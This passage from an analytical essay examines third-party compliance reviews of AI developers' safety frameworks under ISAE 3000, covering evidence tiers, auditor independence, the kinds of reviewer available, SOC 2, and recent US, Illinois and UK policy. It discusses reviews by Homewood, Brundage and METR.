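Homewood and colleagues expect three benefits from third-party reviews of whether a company follows its AI safety framework. Employees would follow the framework more closely, outsiders would have better grounds for trusting the company, and its board and other staff would learn what happens in practice. Rival developers are among those outsiders, and they may feel less pressure to release untested models if they know that competitors are keeping their promises. The evidence for the effect on employees comes from other fields, including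 a study in which people worked better when they expected an audit. It makes a similar effect plausible at AI developers but doesn't show how large it would be.

Reviews also have drawbacks. Reviewers can leak secrets, and one study cited by Homewood and colleagues found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take money and management time, and a wrong conclusion can create false confidence or unfairly damage a reputation. Homewood and colleagues suggest ordinary precautions, such as logging which files reviewers open and appointing one person to deal with them. Getting employees to speak openly is probably harder. They may fear retaliation or legal trouble, and may lose money if a bad finding delays a launch. Private interviews and whistleblower protection help only if staff trust them.

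Homewood and colleagues sort the available information into four tiers. The late test of the fourteenth model, from the earlier example of 20 releases, shows how they differ:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes, public documents and managers' signed statements. These would show who was supposed to approve the release.
- **Procedural:** process documents, internal reports and approval emails. These would show the dates that staff recorded for the test and the approval.
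- **Operational:** staff interviews, meetings that the reviewer attends, and step-by-step observation of a process. The reviewer might learn whether the officer normally reads test results before signing.
- **Technical:** system logs, evaluation results, monitoring tools and the reviewer's own tests. Logs might reveal when the test really ran, even if a manager had backdated the record.

Each further tier gives the reviewer firmer grounds for a conclusion, but generally exposes more sensitive material.

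### From a framework to yes-or-no controls

The reviewer must also decide how to make the framework measurable. The easiest way is to grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. Readers can match each grade to the published text, but the grade for a vague commitment is open to interpretation.

Alternatively, the developer can translate its commitments into objectives, and the objectives into controls, which are policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough to use) accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, and the reviewer marks each as implemented or not. The evidence and results below are invented for the developer with 20 releases.

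| Control | Possible evidence | Implemented? |
|---|---|---|
| Two team members monitor the safety case | Appointment records, interviews | Yes |
| The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents | The protocol, incident records | Yes |
| Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback | Feedback tickets | Yes |
| Staff review the possible threats every quarter | Minutes of four reviews | Yes |
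| The team meets about the safety case after each release | Minutes of 19 meetings, none for the fourteenth model | No |

The team missed one meeting in 20, and it was the one for the fourteenth model, the most capable of the year. A practitioner might therefore judge the omission material and qualify the conclusion. The yes-or-no list has no weights that would lead a reviewer to the same result. A reader could summarise it as 80% compliance, because four of the five controls pass, or as near-perfect compliance, because the team held 19 of the 20 meetings. Neither figure is much use, because neither reflects which model's meeting was missed.

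Homewood and colleagues propose that the reviewer test a random set of controls for each objective. If one of five controls had failed, a reviewer who tested three at random would have a 40% chance of missing it. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner seeking reasonable assurance would design the work around the risks, and would probably look early at what happened after the most important release.

Even five passes would not prove that the safety case was accurate. The team could meet after every release and still overlook a new tool that undermined the safety case's argument. The practitioner would therefore have to limit the conclusion to the controls. The developer, or a firm it hires, also writes the controls before the review. This makes the criteria clearer but gives the developer a second chance to make them easy to meet.

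The remaining option is to rate how mature each process is. In Homewood and colleagues' example, a developer has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds. At level 1, it makes few or no forecasts. At level 3, often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. At level 5, it forecasts as accurately as the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think a maturity rating probably goes beyond a compliance review, because the developer has to define several levels when compliance needs only one.

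Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act raise the same problem, because some legal duties are very general, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The European Commission's rules require reasonable assurance, and auditors' conclusions can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. But the firms had to construct their own benchmarks, as Brown noted, so legal backing does not make a criterion measurable. Safety frameworks may be even harder to audit, since a developer decides what its voluntary policy means, whereas courts and regulators can gradually settle the meaning of a law.

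### Three packages and the assurance they could support

After the review, a developer could disclose nothing, announce only that a review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with planned follow-up. It could also tell some groups more than others. Nuclear plant operators sometimes announce a peer review but keep its results confidential. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write any summary, since readers may suspect a developer of leaving out unfavorable findings.

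If the reviewer finds breaches, the developer could continue anyway, or it could delay actions such as training or releasing a model until it complies in key areas or in all areas. Homewood and colleagues would let the developer first decide which findings it agrees with, which considerably weakens the threat of delay.

Reviews could take place whenever the developer likes, at fixed intervals, or after events such as a planned release. A developer that chooses freely can wait for a good moment. Fixed dates tempt staff to behave well only around the review. If the review is tied to a release, that good behaviour comes when the risk is high, but the review may delay the launch.

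Homewood and colleagues combine the options into three packages, which a company can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with several kinds of expert |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| Assessment | Framework as written | A few controls | Detailed controls |
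| Disclosure | Public learns that a review took place | Public learns the overall result; key groups get a summary | Public gets a summary; key groups get detailed results |
| Response to breaches | No delay | Delay until compliant in a few key areas | Delay until compliant in a broader set of key areas |
| Timing | No schedule | Yearly | Yearly |

They consider the minimalist and more ambitious packages achievable for a leading developer's first review. They do not match the packages to ISAE 3000's levels of assurance, so the following is only a plausible reading of the standard.

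The minimalist package probably could not support even limited assurance on a whole framework, because organisation charts and managers' statements contain little evidence of daily practice. It could be enough for a narrow promise, such as Anthropic's promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which anyone can check against public records. The more ambitious package could support limited assurance if its few controls covered the promises that matter to users.

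Reasonable assurance would probably require something like the comprehensive package, in which the reviewer can watch controls operate and inspect the logs. But Homewood and colleagues allow companies to withhold sources they consider too sensitive or costly, and a reviewer without crucial logs might have to disclaim a conclusion. The choices on disclosure, response and timing have little effect on the level of assurance, since a board could obtain reasonable assurance without telling anyone or delaying anything.

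### Compliance and adequacy

In a compliance review, a practitioner checks whether a developer follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review covers whether the framework would manage the risks well enough if followed. If a framework required an officer's signature before each release but no testing, a practitioner could correctly give a clean opinion on compliance with reasonable assurance, and readers would learn nothing about whether the models were safe.

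Many AI safety frameworks leave much unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades twelve of them, finds that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. Several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any developer breaking its commitments. Seven of the twelve score zero for involving internal auditors.

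An incident at Anthropic shows that compliance and safety can diverge. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the 11-month lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded a verdict it had given in February. Anthropic's current policy requires it either to keep to the descriptions of safeguards in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic could therefore report a lapse and still comply with that clause. A reviewer would also have to consider Anthropic's separate statement that it will maintain such protections, and might reach a different conclusion.

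Defenders of compliance reviews can reply that verified compliance is informative even when the framework is weak. Once outsiders know that a developer follows its framework, they can criticise the framework without guessing whether it describes what the developer does. Homewood and colleagues also suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer definition, which would expose some of the weak ones.

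This reply is convincing for readers who study both the framework and the review, but less so for people who see only a headline saying that a developer passed. Compliance reviews could also encourage developers to promise less. One lesson Anthropic drew from its 2024 check was that it needed more flexibility in its policies, and a flexible policy is easier to follow. A published list of vague commitments would create some pressure against this, but a private one probably would not.

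### The reviews that Anthropic and G42 promised

Anthropic promises to commission a third-party review of its main procedural commitments roughly once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic does not specify a level of assurance or promise to publish the result. Its public log of the policy, up to late May 2026, includes the check it did itself in 2024 but no third-party compliance review.

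G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, launched its AI safety framework in February 2025 (Cabral, *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern*, 2025). In its announcement, G42 promised annual external reviews to ensure compliance. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* covers its governing bodies, risk assessments and testing, but it is the company's own account and so does not provide an outside conclusion on those processes.

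As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published a third-party compliance review, so the identity of any reviewers and the level of assurance they gave are not public either. Either company could still have commissioned a review privately.

Outsiders have examined Anthropic's reasoning about risk more openly. Its policy requires an external review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, requests one. It also requires a review if the report covers models that Anthropic judges able to automate AI research and is too redacted for readers to assess its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar. But according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR had already worked on several reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports over the previous year.

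In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A compliance reviewer might have confirmed that Anthropic assessed the threshold and published its reasoning on time. METR asked whether the assessment was right, which is closer to what most readers want to know.

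METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ISAE 3000 would allow this, because a practitioner has to summarise the work but does not have to publish the evidence, although readers would need to see the criteria.

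In mid-October 2026, about three weeks before METR published these two documents, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators with such access can verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments, but that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

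## Independence and competence of those who give the assurance

Even when the criteria are clear, readers depend on whoever applies them. METR, whose team has access at Anthropic similar to an employee's, is not an accounting firm. Organisations like it may use ISAE 3000 only if they follow ethics and quality rules at least as strict as those for accountants.

### Who may use the standard

In paragraphs 3 and 4 of ISAE 3000, the IAASB assumes that the team follows the international ethics code for accountants and that the firm runs a quality system under an IAASB standard, now called ISQM 1. Other professional rules or legal requirements can take the place of the code or the standard if they are "at least as demanding". A quality system covers matters such as which clients the firm accepts, how it trains staff, who reviews their work and how it corrects failures.

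A competent practitioner who is not an accountant may claim to comply with ISAE 3000 on the same terms, and must name in the report the ethical and quality rules applied. An AI evaluation group could therefore issue an ISAE 3000 report without employing an accountant. Its ethical and quality rules would first have to be as demanding as those for accountants, and ISAE 3000 does not specify who judges whether they are. A professional body can discipline an accountant who falsely claims compliance, but a nonprofit evaluator may risk little beyond its reputation.

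The IAASB distinguishes assurance skills, such as planning an engagement and weighing evidence, from expertise in the subject. Whoever leads the engagement needs both assurance skills and enough knowledge of the subject to accept responsibility for the conclusion. Neither a virologist with no assurance training nor an accountant who knew nothing about language models could lead a check of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks.

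### Independence of mind and in appearance

The accountants' ethics code divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without being swayed by anything that compromises professional judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the practitioner's integrity or objectivity. An evaluator who owned shares in the developer might judge its releases honestly and still lack independence in appearance. Appearance matters because intended users who learn of the shares have no way to observe whether the evaluator was honest.

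The IAASB (2026) lists five kinds of threat to objectivity. The examples below are illustrative.

| Threat | How it could arise in an AI engagement |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | The firm wants the developer's fee again next year |
| Self-review | The firm helped design the tests or controls that it now checks |
| Familiarity | A team member used to work for the developer, or has sat among its staff for months |
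| Advocacy | The firm has campaigned for the developer's position on a new law |
| Intimidation | The developer hints that a harsh report would end access to future models |

A practitioner has to remove a threat to independence, reduce it to an acceptable level or turn down the work. Giving an evaluator a desk at the developer improves the evidence, since the evaluator can see how staff behave on an ordinary day, but it also increases the familiarity threat.

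### Six kinds of reviewer

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of organisation that could review a developer's compliance with its safety framework.

| Reviewer | AI expertise | Risk management | Compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
| AI evaluation firms, such as METR | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
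| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms, such as BABL AI | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, and at least one co-author is affiliated with METR. Some of the ratings may be out of date. Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluation firms had no experience of compliance reviews, but METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is at least related work.

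Some strengths have drawbacks that a rating cannot show. Law firms are good at interviewing witnesses, and legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure, but a report withheld from regulators and customers is of little use to them. The Big Four accounting firms audit nearly all large companies, but they may consider AI reviews too small a market to justify the risk to their reputations.

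Homewood and colleagues treat independence separately from the five criteria. They advise developers to avoid reviewers that sell them other services, such as consulting or model evaluations. That advice could exclude some of the evaluation firms that know a developer's models best.

A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm are the only pair of reviewer types in which at least one partner is rated "high" on every criterion. Homewood and colleagues use this pair as their example of a hybrid review, because the accountants know how to run a compliance review and the evaluators understand the models. Their claim that the pair would still handle secrets well is less convincing. If both firms hold the developer's confidential files, a leak from either would expose them, so the pair may be only as secure as the evaluator, which is rated "medium".

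### How the rules on experts would govern the pairing

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to set up a hybrid review. The developer can hire each firm separately, hire them together as a consortium, or hire one firm that subcontracts the other. They warn that shared responsibility can blur accountability. Of the three, subcontracting fits ISAE 3000 best, with the accounting firm as practitioner and the evaluation firm as its external expert.

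Suppose an accounting firm wants an evaluation firm's help in judging whether the developer's tests on its 20 releases met the release rules. Under the IAASB's rules, the accounting firm must do four things:

1. Evaluate whether the evaluation firm has the necessary competence, capabilities and objectivity, and ask about interests and relationships that could threaten its objectivity. "Capabilities" includes having enough time and resources for the job.
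2. Learn enough about AI evaluation to understand the expert's field.
3. Agree on the nature, scope and objectives of the expert's work.
4. Evaluate whether that work is adequate for the engagement.

Amendments to ISAE 3000 effective from 15 December 2026 ban practitioners from using an unfit expert's work. They also refer practitioners to the ethics code, which may require the expert to disclose its interests in writing and may bar the practitioner from using an expert whose objectivity the practitioner cannot determine. Uncertainty about an evaluator's ties to an AI developer could therefore be enough to rule the evaluator out.

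This could happen often in AI, because the same few organisations do much of the testing. The IAASB warns that there may be no sufficient safeguard if the expert played a significant role in preparing the information being examined. If the evaluation firm ran the developer's tests on the fourteenth model, it would be a poor choice to judge whether those tests met the rules. Another evaluator with the right skills could do so, if one were available.

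An external expert is not part of the engagement team, so the accountants' independence rules do not automatically apply. The practitioner instead judges the expert's objectivity, which leaves more room for discretion. Experts on the accounting firm's staff do have to meet the independence rules, so a firm could reduce the problem by hiring AI evaluators, though it would have to compete with AI developers for them.

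The accounting firm alone would be responsible for the conclusion. It may mention the expert in its report, but not in a way that implies the firm is less responsible. Brundage and colleagues, who do not base their proposal on ISAE 3000, also want one lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit. They recognise that a lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor does all the work, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

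An accounting firm that signs the assurance report must still be competent to judge whether its expert's methods and assumptions are reasonable, and Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four's AI expertise as low. An accountant can readily check that the evaluators tested the right version of a model, but judging whether they tried hard enough to draw out its dangerous abilities requires much of the expertise they were hired for.

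The evaluation firm could lead instead, with accountants helping on process and records. It would then need its own quality system and ethics rules, and everyone on its team would have to be independent of the developer. This arrangement may be better for conclusions about what a model can do, but it would take longer to set up.

### Who chooses and pays

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can reward a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues point out that banning fees tied to the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for more work. Evaluators that charge nothing have a similar problem if they depend on the developer for access to its next model. Homewood and colleagues note an opposing pressure on auditors to protect their reputations, because developers want reputable auditors.

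A common safeguard is to limit how much of a firm's income comes from one client. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% of annual fees, and warn that these may be hard to meet in a small industry. A firm that audited only frontier developers, for equal fees, would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%. METR lists twelve developers with safety frameworks, so if each hired one auditor, only one such firm could meet that limit. A specialist could also take on other kinds of clients, or the limit could be higher. The fee would be a tiny share of a Big Four firm's income, which is an advantage of using one.

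Brundage and colleagues propose several further remedies, each with costs:

- **Disclosure.** Auditors would publish their financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favorable auditor. This is cheap, but a reader who learns of a conflict still has to decide how much to discount the report.
- **Cooling-off periods.** People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait. Only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation, so long waits could exclude many of the best. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor.
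- **Limits on shareholding.** Lead auditors would hold no direct equity in the developer, while others on the audit could hold it if they disclosed it. The accountants' code is stricter and bars everyone on the assurance team from holding a direct financial interest in the client.
- **Other payers.** Insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay. There is little evidence on how well these models work, and Brundage and colleagues do not choose between them.
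- **An overseer of auditors.** A nonprofit with government backing would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in having insurers pay for audits, because insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has an interest in the idea. However, Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits operational risks from using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer whose policies exclude a catastrophe has little financial reason to pay for a careful audit of that risk. A levy or public fund could pay for such audits, although someone would still have to choose the auditors.

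Under new payment models, such as payment by a fund, auditors can still be incompetent. An overseer would address this weakness, but creating one may require new laws, and its rules could lag behind the technology. AI companies or auditors could also capture it. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries significant representation on its board and let several governments appoint members. This would reduce the risk of capture but might slow decisions.

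Holding auditors to account could also lead them to refuse the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, since they have far less money than the developers they examine. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but caution that broad protection could leave nobody liable for harm.

### SOC 2 as a warning and a model

Many technology companies already buy SOC 2 reports, a form of assurance about a service provider's controls. An independent US accountant examines the controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The examination follows US attestation standards rather than ISAE 3000, but its structure is similar. A "Type 1" report covers the design of controls at one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period.

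SOC 2 shows that accountants can routinely examine technical controls for many clients and give business customers a report they know how to use. Brundage and colleagues consider such conventional security auditing mature, and some leading AI developers already pay for it. They find assessment of AI-specific risks, such as attacks designed to fool a model, far less developed. A clean SOC 2 report could show that a developer controls who can log in to its systems, but not that its models refuse to help build weapons.

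In a SOC 2 engagement, the company describes the system and selects the controls, and a careless auditor could reuse the same template for client after client. A customer who only asks whether a supplier "has a SOC 2" would not notice. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones and argues that a credible market prevents this.

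The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the criteria for SOC 2, has joined with AIUC to add AI testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes their joint offering, which pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. The certification includes quarterly technical tests.

This division of labor is sensible because accountants examine the controls and testers examine the system's behavior. Quarterly tests also suit software that changes often. But AI agents in business use are a narrower subject than a frontier developer's whole safety framework, and a certificate differs from an accountant's opinion. Readers would need to check whether the opinion covers the technical results or is only published alongside them.

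### The accord, Illinois and the UK

In a White House accord of 29 September 2026, six of the largest AI companies publicly committed to robust internal controls and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would evaluate the reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the steps are voluntary.

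The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the internal team and the auditor will "monitor model safety". Monitoring differs from assessing whether controls work. If an auditor's monitoring becomes one of the company's safeguards, the auditor could end up reviewing its own work.

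The order of the deadlines is also awkward. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place, a month after they are due to hire auditors. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner must decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting an engagement. A company could hire a firm in December to prepare, and agree on the assurance work later, but Stan reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

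Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would probably benefit from the minimum qualifications Desai wants. The auditor writing for Federal News Network has a similar interest in calling for rules. Their objection is still good, because without such rules a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them and call that firm independent.

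*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Unlike a signatory of the accord, a developer covered by the law cannot respond to a bad report by giving up audits.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) concerns the quality of assurance providers and does not require anyone to hire one. It names neither ISAE 3000 nor a level of assurance. The government considered three ways to raise quality:

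| Option | What it would check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individuals' skills and conduct | The required mix of skills is unclear, and there is no clear route into the field |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Methods are still changing, and certification can be slow and costly |
| Accreditation | The organisation's competence and impartiality | Few suitable standards exist |

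The government chose to start with individuals, and judged the market too immature for the other two options to deliver their full benefits. It planned a consortium that would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need. Professional certification or registration could follow.

The options partly meet the conditions that ISAE 3000 presupposes, though the government does not make the comparison. A code of ethics for AI assurance could help practitioners who are not accountants meet the condition on ethics, if it were as demanding as the accountants' code. Accreditation, or certification of a firm's management system, could help the firm meet the condition on quality. Certifying a method would satisfy neither condition, since a biased or careless firm can use a good method.

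Esther Mallowah, head of tech policy at ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, says in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that ISAE 3000 can be applied to AI assurance. She says it is open to debate how far the standard is sufficient and what further guidance or standards are needed.
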